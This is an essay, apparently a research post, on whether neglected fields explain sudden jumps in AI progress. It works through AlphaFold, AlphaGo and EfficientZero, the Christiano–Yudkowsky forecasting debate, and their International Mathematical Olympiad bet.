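AlphaFold 2's lead over the old trend is harder to measure because the scale stops at 100. If the average gain before 2018 was ten points per contest, as AlQuraishi's and automatic-ally's figures imply, the trend was five points a year. Starting from AlphaFold's 58 in 2018, that trend would have reached 68 by 2020. Even a perfect score that year would have been only 6.4 years ahead of the trend, so no result could have passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

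Measuring the remaining error instead avoids this ceiling. When AI Impacts studied image recognition, it similarly looked at the logarithm of the error rate as well as the rate itself. In protein prediction, the error would have fallen from about 80 points in 2012 to 60 in 2016, or 7% a year. AlphaFold 2 left an error of 7.6 points, which that trend would not have reached for another two decades.

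| Result | Trend assumed | Approximate jump |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 5 points a year, as from 2012 to 2016 | 1.6 years |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 1.4 points a year, including the flat decade before 2012 | 11 years |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 5 points a year | 5 years |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Error falling by 7% a year | 22 years |

These numbers are rough. The 2018 score is an average over the hardest targets, while the 2020 score is a median over all targets, which makes AlphaFold 2's lead look larger than it was. But correcting for this would change the results less than the choice of trend does. An assessor could use the first and third rows to deny that either system was a jump, or the other rows to claim that both were.

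### A crowded field by headcount

In 2018 AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with probably a total in the low hundreds of researchers, were working on protein structure prediction, and that some had been doing so for decades. AlQuraishi contrasted this with Go, which only a handful of researchers had worked on. That year's protein structure prediction contest attracted 98 groups from 21 countries. DeepMind had a team of about ten.

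Measured by headcount, DeepMind produced a jump in a crowded field. In the hypothetical field with 2,000 person-years of past work, a 40-person-year project gained about 0.2 years. AlphaFold 2 gained at least five years by the estimates above. To produce that difference, each person-year at DeepMind would have had to achieve more than 20 times as much as an ordinary one.

The result for money is less clear. At $150,000 each, 200 researchers' salaries would total $30 million a year, more than the $20 million that counted as crowded in the invented glue field. But many of the researchers were students and recent graduates. If the average cost was $60,000, the total would be $12 million, and the field would count as neglected.

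Drug companies had added little to this total. AlQuraishi complained that they employed hundreds of thousands of people and had an obvious interest in proteins, yet spent almost nothing on better prediction methods. This fits poorly with Christiano's claim that valuable problems attract many people. Even if better predictions were worth a lot of money to the industry, it left the work to universities and then to a company with almost no experience of biology.

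However, the companies may have had less to gain than it seemed. AlQuraishi wrote in his 2020 essay that even AlphaFold 2 would probably not change drug discovery much in the short term, because most of the cost of developing a drug comes later, from testing its effects on living bodies. He explained that he had criticised the companies for neglecting basic science, not for missing an immediate profit. If he is right about the costs, their lack of interest fits Christiano's claim reasonably well.

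AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over decades. Governments and universities paid for that work. AlQuraishi partly credits DeepMind's success to the Structural Genomics Initiative, a large programme that added to the known structures. Like the cost of the glue measurements, this spending shouldn't count as rival effort. But it can't explain why DeepMind won, because every academic group could use the same data.

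Compute is also difficult to score. AlQuraishi thought the academic groups together had considerable computing resources. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 of Google's specialised AI processors for several weeks, which he called a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for a problem of this type. The field may have been well supplied if its many small clusters are counted together, but if a method needs one large machine, dozens of groups with small machines may all have been unable to try it.

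The clearest evidence of neglect is in engineering. AlQuraishi said academic laboratories had almost no well-paid software engineers, and he thought much of AlphaFold's success came from the team's ability to train models on large computer systems. He attributed about half of the 2018 improvement to good engineering of the neural network and the other half to a few simple ideas.

### Was academic organisation to blame?

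AlQuraishi's 2018 essay describes the field as both crowded and neglected. Soon after counting the dozens of groups and their decades of work, he asks, "How can a problem of such vital importance be so badly neglected?" He answers that the researchers were badly organised.

Academic groups kept their methods secret until each contest was over, so the field effectively shared its discoveries once every two years, rather than every few months as in most of machine learning. AlQuraishi pointed to two groups whose combined work might have matched AlphaFold. Jinbo Xu's group had learned to predict the distances between parts of a protein, while others predicted only whether the parts touched. Zhang's group had cruder predictions but a much better method of turning them into a shape. Both groups worked largely in secret, and nobody combined their advances in time for the 2018 contest.

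DeepMind had also tried many complicated approaches. Halfway through the contest, the team found that a simple, standard method of adjusting the shape to fit the predicted distances worked well enough, and dropped most of the others. AlQuraishi doubted that the team would have found this solution without the people and computers to test ideas quickly. The assumption that folding needed a complicated second stage was so well established that most researchers, including DeepMind's at first, found it hard to question.

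After AlphaFold 2, he gave most of the credit to the particular people on the team and ranked organisation next, ahead of money and computers. DeepMind's researchers were experienced professionals who had little administration to do and all worked toward one result. Universities rely on students who soon leave, and they reward individual achievement. DeepMind's contest summary of AlphaFold 2 listed 18 joint first authors, which would make little sense for people building separate academic careers.

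This account persuasively explains why ten people could beat several hundred, but a supporter who accepts it has changed the meaning of neglect from few people or little money to poor coordination among those who tried. None of the four measures covers coordination, which would be difficult to measure before the winner of a contest is known.

Yudkowsky offered a different explanation in 2021. He saw AlphaFold 2 as a combination of many techniques with precedents scattered around AI, and he thought only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something that complicated without an example to follow. On his view, reorganising the universities might not have helped much, because they lacked this rare skill. He also cited the shock of researchers in the field, who had seen the first AlphaFold and still did not expect anything like the second.

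The order of events supports Yudkowsky to some extent. In 2018 AlQuraishi warned against too much optimism because DeepMind could be new to the field only once and its engineering might not bring the same benefit again. This is close to what the neglect explanation predicts, which is that a well-funded newcomer should make its largest gain on arrival and smaller gains later. But DeepMind's second entry brought a much larger gain than its first.

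Other groups had learned from the first entry, too, because DeepMind described AlphaFold at the 2018 contest in enough detail for many of them to reproduce its results right away. Two years later they knew how it worked and what a large, organised team could do, but AlphaFold 2 still performed far better than their programs. Its new design processed the related sequences directly, where earlier methods had summarised them first. DeepMind also trained the whole system together to produce the final shape. AlQuraishi had helped pioneer that kind of training with a program that did poorly in 2018.

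Go followed the same pattern. By Christiano's figures, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was hardly ahead of the trend, and most of the lead came with AlphaGo Zero, after DeepMind had entered the field. Supporters of the neglect explanation can reply that a new project takes a few years to use up the easy gains, and that DeepMind was still increasing its effort. That is reasonable, but the explanation then allows jumps for some time after a large laboratory arrives, and supporters would have to say for how long.

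By 2022 most of the field had adopted DeepMind's approach. According to Nature's *After AlphaFold*, the most successful entries in that year's contest all built on AlphaFold. AlQuraishi said the remaining problems would be harder because researchers had already made the easy gains. Academic groups could evidently use the method once they had it, which suggests they had lacked the design more than the staff or equipment to run it. This favours an explanation based on ideas over one based on resources.

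### Scoring both fields

The table uses the same yearly levels for a crowded field as the glue example. It scores protein folding separately for 2018 and 2020 because DeepMind had joined the field by the time it built AlphaFold 2.

| Measure | Go before AlphaGo | Proteins before AlphaFold | Proteins before AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Neglected | Crowded | Crowded |
| Money | Neglected | Unclear: perhaps $12 million to $30 million a year | Unclear: depends on DeepMind's budget |
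| Compute | Neglected | Unclear: many small clusters | Unclear: depends on whether DeepMind's computers count |
| Engineering | Neglected | Neglected | Unclear: depends on whether DeepMind's own team counts |

Go fits the neglect explanation on whichever measure a supporter prefers. The main doubt is whether Go's jump was large enough to need explaining. AlphaFold's 2018 result raises a similar doubt, since it was less than two years ahead of the recent trend.

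AlphaFold 2 is the case that could count against the explanation, but whether it does depends almost entirely on how neglect is measured. If the measure is the number of researchers, AlphaFold 2 was a large jump in a crowded field. An assessor who counts engineers instead can call the field neglected only by leaving out DeepMind's. Christiano defines a field as everyone trying to do the task, which would include DeepMind's team, money and computers from 2018 onward.

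The choice of measure also affects what AlphaFold 2 implies for AI in general. If a lack of engineers and coordination caused the jump, Christiano's forecast is fairly safe, because the leading AI companies have plenty of both. But if the relevant measure is the number of researchers, protein folding already had several hundred specialists when a much smaller team made the jump, so the same might happen in a larger field.

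The neglect scores for both fields are weak evidence. Although the metrics existed before the jumps, the neglect scores were assigned afterward. AlQuraishi called protein prediction neglected only after DeepMind had won, and Christiano reconstructed the history of Go five years after AlphaGo. The levels in the table come from an invented example, and nobody had agreed to them beforehand.

Go comes closest to an exception. According to the game developer Alex Champandard, experts at a meeting on AI in games about a year before AlphaGo's victory generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. They recognised the game's neglect before anyone knew the result, but he reports no measure of effort and no estimate of how much faster progress would be.

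## Explaining a jump after it has happened

Unlike the experts Champandard described, most people who explain a jump by neglect do so only after seeing it. Christiano was in that position in November 2021, when Yudkowsky confronted him with EfficientZero. They argued in writing, so readers can check what each believed before the facts were known.

### The argument over EfficientZero

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, a program trained on 26 games for 100,000 steps each. Each step covers four frames, though people in the debate called the steps themselves frames. The program therefore saw 400,000 frames of each game, or about two hours of play. On the standard scale, random play scores 0 and a professional tester with two hours' practice scores 1. EfficientZero averaged 1.94, and the previous record holder, an academic program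 called SPR, averaged 0.70.

Christiano and Yudkowsky began discussing the result on 3 November. Yudkowsky wrote that, if true, it struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of present-day AI. He thought DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero, the program Ye's team had built on, and he regarded programs of this type as the main route to AGI. But he warned that he couldn't easily tell how much practice MuZero would have needed to play as well as the team's program.

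Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, did not see a huge leap at first. Ye's team had given the improvement as 170% and 180%, which Shah took to mean scores 1.7 and 1.8 times as high. He then realised the figures meant 2.7 and 2.8 times, which he called a bigger deal but still not crazy. Yudkowsky thought the ratio of scores meant little. He emailed one of the researchers to ask how much more practice the earlier program would have needed to catch up.

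Christiano replied that the result didn't falsify his view. He agreed that the amount of practice was the natural measure. He asked whether DeepMind had designed MuZero to learn from so little practice, how fast programs had been improving on this test, and how much work had gone into it. He also offered to state his predictions before future results came in.

Yudkowsky answered that if EfficientZero was a huge jump, Christiano had to "defy or excuse" it, meaning he could dispute the result or explain why such a jump could happen here but not later, but he couldn't treat it as perfectly normal. Yudkowsky also passed on an estimate by gwern, the pseudonymous writer who had shared the paper for discussion in the post *EfficientZero* (2021). gwern guessed that MuZero would have needed about four times as much practice to match the new program.

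The next day Christiano compared that estimate with the fourfold and twofold gains he guessed for the two years before, and did not find it mind-blowing. He suspected that the latest gain was really more than fourfold, and so possibly surprising. But he had used MuZero as the middle step. SPR was better at this test, and using it instead would make the middle gain larger and the last one smaller. He denied that he had to defy or excuse anything, since he had only ever called such jumps more or less likely.

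That afternoon, Barnes passed on her friend's report that DeepMind had tried the central idea before it began focusing on learning from little practice, and Christiano found that DeepMind had just released a paper on a very similar method.

On 5 November Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked why the argument hadn't ended with the fourfold estimate. Yudkowsky said he had first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the usual rate of software improvement and didn't challenge Christiano.

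Three weeks later Christiano pointed out that the gain was much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, that DeepMind had similar results of its own, and that DeepMind didn't seem to have cared much about the test. He said he would have moved toward Yudkowsky's view if only one of these had been true. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point", meaning credit for having given a higher probability to what happened. Yudkowsky thought he had rushed to share exciting news without allowing for how often such news is exaggerated.

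### How large the jump was

The comparison of scores depends heavily on Breakout, where EfficientZero scored about 14 times the human level. Without that game, EfficientZero's average falls from 2.8 to 2.0 times SPR's. SPR still did better on nine of the 26 games. Christiano counted only about eight games with large gains that were clearly faster than the earlier trend, although he didn't think this made the overall progress small.

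gwern's estimate is uncertain too, because it assumes that scores rise in proportion to practice. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested a version of MuZero that learns repeatedly from stored experience. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, they found that equal steps in score took exponentially more practice. If that holds generally, MuZero may have been further behind than it looked.

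DeepMind reports scores for this version of MuZero after 20 million frames per game, and Ye's team reports them after 400,000, which was EfficientZero's allowance. As a rough check, if every doubling of practice between those two points raised the score by the same amount, MuZero would have matched EfficientZero's average score with about 4 times as much practice as EfficientZero had, but its median score with about 26 times as much. The second figure is probably too high, because DeepMind's results cover 57 games, including harder ones.

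A trend published before the jump helps to put these figures in context. In February 2021 Dorner, in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the practice programs needed to reach a fixed standard on Atari had halved every 10 to 18 months. A gain can be converted into years by counting the halvings it contains:

years ahead = log₂(gain) × halving time − years since the earlier program

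| Gain | Years since the earlier program | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times, gwern's estimate | 1 | 0.7 to 2 |
| 10 times, enough for a sudden takeoff in Yudkowsky's view | 1 | 1.8 to 4 |
| 26 times, from median scores | 1 | 2.9 to 6 |
| 500 times, compared with DeepMind's DQN of 2015 | 6.75 | 0.7 to 6.7 |

The last row uses the most dramatic comparison in Ye's paper, with a program more than six years older. Even that doesn't reach the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. Dorner's trend covers larger amounts of practice than this test allows, but progress with very little practice had recently been faster, which would make the jump smaller still.

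Christiano therefore had two defences: that the jump was modest and that few people had been trying. The first is better supported, and if it is right, he hardly needed the second.

### Whether anyone checked for neglect

Christiano was guessing when he first suggested that DeepMind hadn't designed MuZero for so little practice, although he had seen no evidence to the contrary. He knew that the small academic group behind SPR had held the record. Neither he nor anyone else in the argument said how many people or how much money had been devoted to the test.

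DeepMind's papers mostly support his guess. Schrittwieser's team wanted MuZero to learn from any amount of data, but for programs that learned by playing, they reported no results with fewer than 20 million frames. The similar method that Christiano found is in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021). Anand's team improved MuZero's predictions, as EfficientZero's creators had, but tested it on Atari-like games with changing levels and on a simulated robot arm. They allowed 30 million frames per game, 75 times EfficientZero's allowance.

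Anand was visiting DeepMind from the Mila institute in Montreal and had co-written the SPR paper, so someone who knew both methods well was already combining them at DeepMind, but for a different purpose. Christiano estimated that the combination gave about a twofold improvement. The score on new levels rose by less than that, from 0.50 to 0.64, but one version of the program matched plain MuZero with only a third as much practice.

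However, DeepMind had worked on the two-hour Atari test at least once. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) set a record for learning from little practice by making an older DeepMind program learn more often from stored experience. The older program beat a newer kind of program while using less practice and less computing.

This episode is good evidence that people had neglected the test before 2019. Dorner reports that such retuning, which took no new idea, made the older program more than ten times as efficient, a larger gain than gwern's estimate for EfficientZero. He concluded that some of the recent progress was due more to renewed attention to learning from very little practice than to any conceptual advance. He wrote this nine months before EfficientZero, so he can't have been trying to explain away its performance.

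It is weaker evidence about 2021, because researchers had been paying attention for two years by then. Ye's team calls the test widely used and compares EfficientZero with five earlier methods designed or retuned for that test. If ten people had worked on each method, that would be 50 researchers, half the number that counted as crowded in the glue example. But the list leaves out people whose methods didn't do well enough to be worth comparing.

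*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), which appeared a month after the argument, also describes neglect, saying that many leading Atari programs had ignored learning efficiency. This is weaker evidence about the two-hour test than it seems, because the review recommends a limit of 200 million frames, 500 times what EfficientZero used. Researchers could have ignored that limit while working hard on the two-hour test, or the reverse.

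The remark from Barnes's friend is secondhand and comes from one unnamed person, but Barnes had asked the question before Christiano made most of his case. On the morning of the reply, Christiano thought there was only about a 50% chance that DeepMind found the two-hour test uninteresting. He had therefore guessed at neglect before receiving some evidence for it. This is stronger support than assertion alone, but much weaker than a measurement.

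### When a rescue is legitimate

In the 1840s astronomers had a similar problem with Uranus, which was not following the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without another planet.

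Both proposals were possible because a prediction never follows from a theory alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment tests a whole group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis.

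The neglect explanation predicts no jump on the Atari test only when combined with the assumptions that the field is crowded and that the metric measures progress properly. When EfficientZero appeared, Christiano could keep the explanation by questioning how crowded the field was or how large the jump was, and he questioned both. He could also have kept it by redrawing the field's boundary.

Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, accepted such new assumptions in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) if they made the theory easier to test. He objected to ad hoc changes, which save a theory from a failed prediction without exposing it to any new test. Both of Le Verrier's planets met this standard because astronomers could look for them.

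Imre Lakatos, writing in 1970, also asked whether the new tests succeeded. He thought a line of research was progressing if changes to it predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true. It was degenerating if its supporters only adjusted it to fit facts they already knew. Under this rule, Neptune was a success for Newton's theory and Vulcan was a failure, even though Le Verrier had taken the same kind of risk with both.

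The claim that the Atari test was neglected is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it has consequences that people can check. If the record was easy to beat, as Christiano said, a simple combination of MuZero's search with SPR's better predictions should have beaten it. Ye's team never tested that combination alone, but they removed EfficientZero's three changes one at a time. Removing the better predictions lowered the average score from 1.94 to 0.88. Removing either of the other two changes left it at about 1.5, twice SPR's score. These results make Christiano's claim plausible but don't prove it.

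Neglect also implies that later gains will shrink if more people join the field. Eighteen months after EfficientZero, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presented a program called BBF. It consisted mostly of existing components, performed about as well as EfficientZero and ran at least four times as fast. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, still lists BBF as the best program on the test and ranks its larger neural network as the most important change.

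The best score had improved little in 18 months, although the cost of reaching it had fallen a lot. A supporter of the neglect explanation could have predicted this in 2021, which would have counted as some success by Lakatos's standard. But nobody in the debate did, and a field that advances through rare discoveries could also have a quiet period after one.

### How much a finding of neglect is worth

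In *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober examined why successful predictions seem more impressive than explanations of known facts. Fitting a theory to known facts, which they called accommodation, risks overfitting, where the theory fits accidents in the past data and then does badly on new data. But they didn't think accommodation was always worse than prediction. If the theorist had a sound way to avoid overfitting, it would matter much less whether the theory came before or after the data.

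A supporter of the neglect explanation can easily overfit to past jumps. Suppose neglect has nothing to do with jumps, and each measure of neglect has an even chance of classifying any given field as neglected. A single measure then has a 1 in 32 chance of fitting five past jumps, but a supporter who tries 16 independent measures has a 40% chance of finding at least one that fits all five. That measure would still have only an even chance of fitting the next jump.

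Bayes's theorem shows how much a finding of neglect should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if the explanation is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose analysts who choose their measure of neglect after a jump find neglect 95% of the time if the neglect explanation is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Finding neglect is then very weak evidence for the explanation. If they fixed the measure before the jump, the rates might be 90% and 40%, and finding neglect would be stronger evidence. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the strength of the evidence depends on how often analysts find neglect when the explanation is false.

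| | Measure chosen afterward | Measure fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding neglect if the explanation is true | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of finding neglect if it is false | 90% | 40% |
| Effect on the odds of finding neglect | × 1.06 | × 2.25 |
| Effect on the odds of finding none | × 0.5 | × 0.17 |

Someone who starts with even odds on the neglect explanation would become 51% confident in it after finding neglect with the flexible measure, and 69% confident after finding it with the fixed one. Fifteen independent findings with the flexible measure would be as strong as one with the fixed measure. A critic would also wait a long time for a counterexample with the flexible measure, because even a false explanation would fail only one time in ten.

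Christiano's claim about Atari falls between the two columns. He asked how much earlier work there was and what it aimed to do before he knew the answers, so he didn't invent a standard to suit the case. But he asked after seeing the result, and he didn't say how much effort would have made the test count as crowded. Another analyst could have taken the same five earlier methods as proof that it was crowded.

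### Counting the quiet years

Christiano had good reason to resist the demand that he either dispute the result or explain it away. A single event that he gave a 10% chance is only weak evidence against his view, and critics who list the jumps must also count the fields where no jump happened.

Suppose Christiano gives each of ten crowded fields a 10% chance of a large jump next year, while Yudkowsky gives each 20%. Each jump doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, and each field without one multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. If one field jumps and nine don't, the odds are multiplied by 2 × 0.89⁹, or about 0.69. The year is mild evidence for Christiano, even though Yudkowsky considered the one jump more likely. With two jumps, the factor would be about 1.56, and the year would favour Yudkowsky.

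Yudkowsky accepted the principle. He said that even very jerky progress has to look slow almost all the time, so people should judge the two views over a long period. If progress is jerky, Christiano should gain a little credit most weeks, and Yudkowsky should win back more every year or two.

This defence only works if people state the probabilities and which events they apply to. Christiano said he had obviously given far less than 10% to the publication of this particular result. But he would probably have given more than 10% to the share of progress in the field that comes from jumps like it, unless he had learned that DeepMind had already tried hard. Both statements are reasonable, but being able to choose between them after the event gives someone some of the same freedom as being able to choose the measure of neglect.

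The same standard also has to apply to fields where progress was smooth. Yudkowsky asked whether people who learned little from EfficientZero should also learn little from most graphs of smooth AI progress, since few of those records were highly profitable either. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, and that EfficientZero was itself gradual compared with the takeoffs Yudkowsky imagined. That is a fair answer for graphs from crowded fields. But if supporters discount a jump because few people were working on the problem, they can't count a smooth graph from an equally neglected field as evidence that progress is smooth when many people work on a problem.

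### Whether the decisive field could be neglected too

Yudkowsky also argued that if DeepMind could leave an area alone for two years after building a promising prototype, the same could happen in the area that leads to AGI. This argument doesn't depend on the size of EfficientZero's jump.

Ngo made a similar point about DeepMind, which believed that learning from less practice was important for AGI and used games like Atari to measure progress. He argued that if smooth progress comes from people working directly toward AGI, DeepMind's lack of effort on this problem counts against that idea. Christiano answered that learning an Atari game in two hours was mostly about learning to see, had little to do with how humans learn games, and had no economic value. Shah thought DeepMind was large and varied enough that some people there would disagree.

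Christiano also argued that the Atari test was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He said that if a program like MuZero came within a factor of four of the efficiency needed for valuable work, very many people would already be extremely excited about it. He thought surprises would still be possible but would become milder as the stakes rose.

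This is a reasonable expectation, but the history of the Atari test can't support it. It needs evidence about where companies invest and how quickly they notice new methods. Some of that evidence has since supported him. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about five times as much on compute in 2026 as he guessed the whole world was spending on AI research and development in 2021. But this shows that AI as a whole is crowded, while Yudkowsky was worried about a neglected part of it.

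Yudkowsky also described a danger that wouldn't require a neglected field. He told Karnofsky that he no longer thought it most likely that a group with a few million dollars a year would overtake laboratories spending a billion. In the story he was then drafting, researchers at Google publish what looks like a 20% improvement, and another large project adapts it to make something work that hadn't worked at all before. The effect would be sudden, but a shortage of people or money couldn't explain it because both groups were well funded.

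## Predictions made in advance and how they turned out

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over EfficientZero, Christiano wanted to move on to predictions. He offered to bet on almost anything in AI, including language benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robotics and translation, and named events that would count against his own view. Enough time has passed to check most of what they said.

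### The events Christiano named

Christiano said his view would be in trouble if clever insights in uncrowded fields led to big applications of AI, for instance if EfficientZero's method proved crucial for teaching robots. He also didn't expect an outsider to overtake Google at cheap translation between widely spoken languages. He said one such case would seriously challenge his view even if it was a few orders of magnitude short of transformative AI, and one close to transformative AI would falsify it. He wanted to put numbers on "crowded" and "big" first, but neither side did.

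The predicted surprise in robotics hasn't happened. Developers now teach robots mostly by training large models on human demonstrations or by letting them practise in simulation, and EfficientZero's method isn't a standard part of either.

Chatbots are a less clear case. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, became the biggest new application of AI within months, and it came from language modelling. A year earlier, Christiano had said that language modelling wasn't very competitive and was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. A critic could therefore call ChatGPT a big application from an uncrowded field. But it didn't depend on an insight that others had missed. OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for two years, and several large companies were building their own. A critic might say that settling the matter requires a threshold, and the two men never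 agreed on one.

### Translation in 2024

Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano replied with his median forecast, meaning he thought the real outcome was equally likely to be better or worse. He expected real-time translation to be about as good as that of a bilingual person who listens and types as fast as possible and is better at this than roughly five in six bilingual people. He thought spoken translation would probably exist too, with longer delays and higher costs, but not as a normal part of video calls.

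In his typical scenario for the business side, Google would have a reasonably large lead and give most translation away, translation of that quality would cost about a cent a word, and the whole area would bring in tens of millions of dollars a year.

He was roughly right about quality. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o interpreting a live conversation between an English speaker and an Italian speaker. Google added spoken translation to its video calls only in 2025, so he was right about that too. His price estimate was several hundred times too high, since translating a word of text cost a few thousandths of a cent at GPT-4o's launch prices. His revenue figure was probably too low, since investors valued DeepL, a German translation company, at $2 billion in May 2024.

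He was wrong about Google's lead. General-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic could translate major languages about as well as anything Google offered. But no small group with an obscure technique overtook Google, which was the outcome he had bet against. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest, but both had billions of dollars and worked in the same crowded field of language modelling.

Both men also had this method in mind. Christiano had described a "boring" path to good translation, in which developers train a big language model and then refine it on smaller amounts of better data. Yudkowsky had looked at GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and concluded that it must already understand language well enough for really good translation, if somebody could work out how to use that knowledge. The outcome therefore does little to show whose view was right. Christiano also remarked that the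 transformer was hardly visible on a graph of translation quality over time, which is some evidence that even a very important invention can arrive without a jump in performance on the task it was meant for.

Christiano drew a more general challenge from the example. If Yudkowsky thought a new idea had a 50% chance of destroying the leading companies' work on transformative AI, why did he give less than 10% to the same thing happening in translation? The two cases looked alike to Christiano because Google published a great many papers on both language and translation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed.

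In his other forecast for 2024, Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having a fully self-driving car. At the end of that year, Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver. Christiano would expect slow progress in a field where companies had already spent billions, but Yudkowsky hadn't predicted anything different.

### Why Yudkowsky named so few events

Yudkowsky said that whenever he tried to name a future event on which Christiano would have a strong opinion, Christiano replied that the conditions he had in mind were too unlike today's world. Yudkowsky admitted that he had the same difficulty with his own view that the future is mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions. He also expected business as usual until AI suddenly became dangerous, so in the years before that, he and Christiano would both forecast by extending existing trends and would often agree.

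In a September 2021 conversation with colleagues, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky thought AI would be different from earlier technologies but had no short-term predictions about how. He said big jumps were rare and became much rarer as a technology grew more important and more people cared about it. If Yudkowsky disagreed, he should expect more breaks in measurable trends, and the two could pick some trends and compare probabilities. One reader summarised the complaint as saying that Yudkowsky should either offer bets on events like AlphaGo or stop treating AlphaGo as evidence for his view.

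It is fair to demand predictions made in advance. Someone who finds the future hard to predict should give more probability to extreme outcomes than someone who doesn't. Comparing their forecasts on enough questions would show who was better calibrated, but one or two questions would be too few.

Yudkowsky eventually named some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was. They included $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, and the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much either. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end of the world. None of these events would have tested whether neglect causes jumps.

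### The Olympiad bet

They did find one disagreement they could settle in a few years. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils try to solve six very hard problems over two days. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). They bet on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would solve enough problems for gold under the contest's time limits.

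In November 2021, Christiano first put the chance of gold by 2024 at about 1%. He soon raised this to 4% for gold by the end of 2025. He then reviewed the previous ten contests and found that four solved problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. To him, gold looked out of reach for a very impressive program in four of those contests, tough but possible in four, and possible in two.

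Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recorded the final forecasts in February 2022. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule based on problem number and subject. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance. A gold medal would therefore double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, while four years without one would improve Christiano's by only about a tenth.

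Christiano thought the hardest problems needed a kind of invention that machines were bad at. He wouldn't have been surprised by a bronze or silver medal, and guessed that DeepMind or OpenAI would probably manage at least an honourable mention if they tried seriously. Yudkowsky thought theorem proving had a lot of unused potential. He suspected that realising it would take more investment and one missing idea, like the combination of search and neural networks behind AlphaGo.

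Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed neglect as a possible explanation for AI winning gold before anyone knew the result. Yudkowsky asked whether, if AI won gold in 2024, Christiano would say that researchers had been using small models and that "there wasn't a lot of money there". Christiano replied that easy gains and a few orders of magnitude more spending could bring huge progress, but he still didn't expect that to be enough for gold.

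When he published the terms, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because theorem proving had historically received little investment, had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and had little economic value. Yet he planned to raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to about 50% if AI won, a large change that multiplies the odds by 2.3. He explained that a win would suggest that takeoff depended more on social facts and engineering effort than on the slow, smooth growth of AI models. So even a jump in a neglected field would have weakened his forecast, though for a reason separate from the neglect explanation.

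### From silver to perfect scores

In 2024 DeepMind's programs scored 28 of 42 points on the International Math Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. According to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, a new DeepMind system in 2025 read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the time limit and scored 35 points. OpenAI got the same score. Willison noted, in a blog post with the same title as Luong and Lockhart's, that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6.

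Christiano conceded the bet. Shortly before the contest, he had commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics over four years was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. His main worry in 2022 had been that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky with an easy set of problems. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

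His separate forecast about the hardest problem held up, partly because of his rule for identifying that problem. In 2024 DeepMind solved problem 6, but the rule selected problem 3 as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. DeepMind didn't solve problem 3. In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, which both companies failed to solve.

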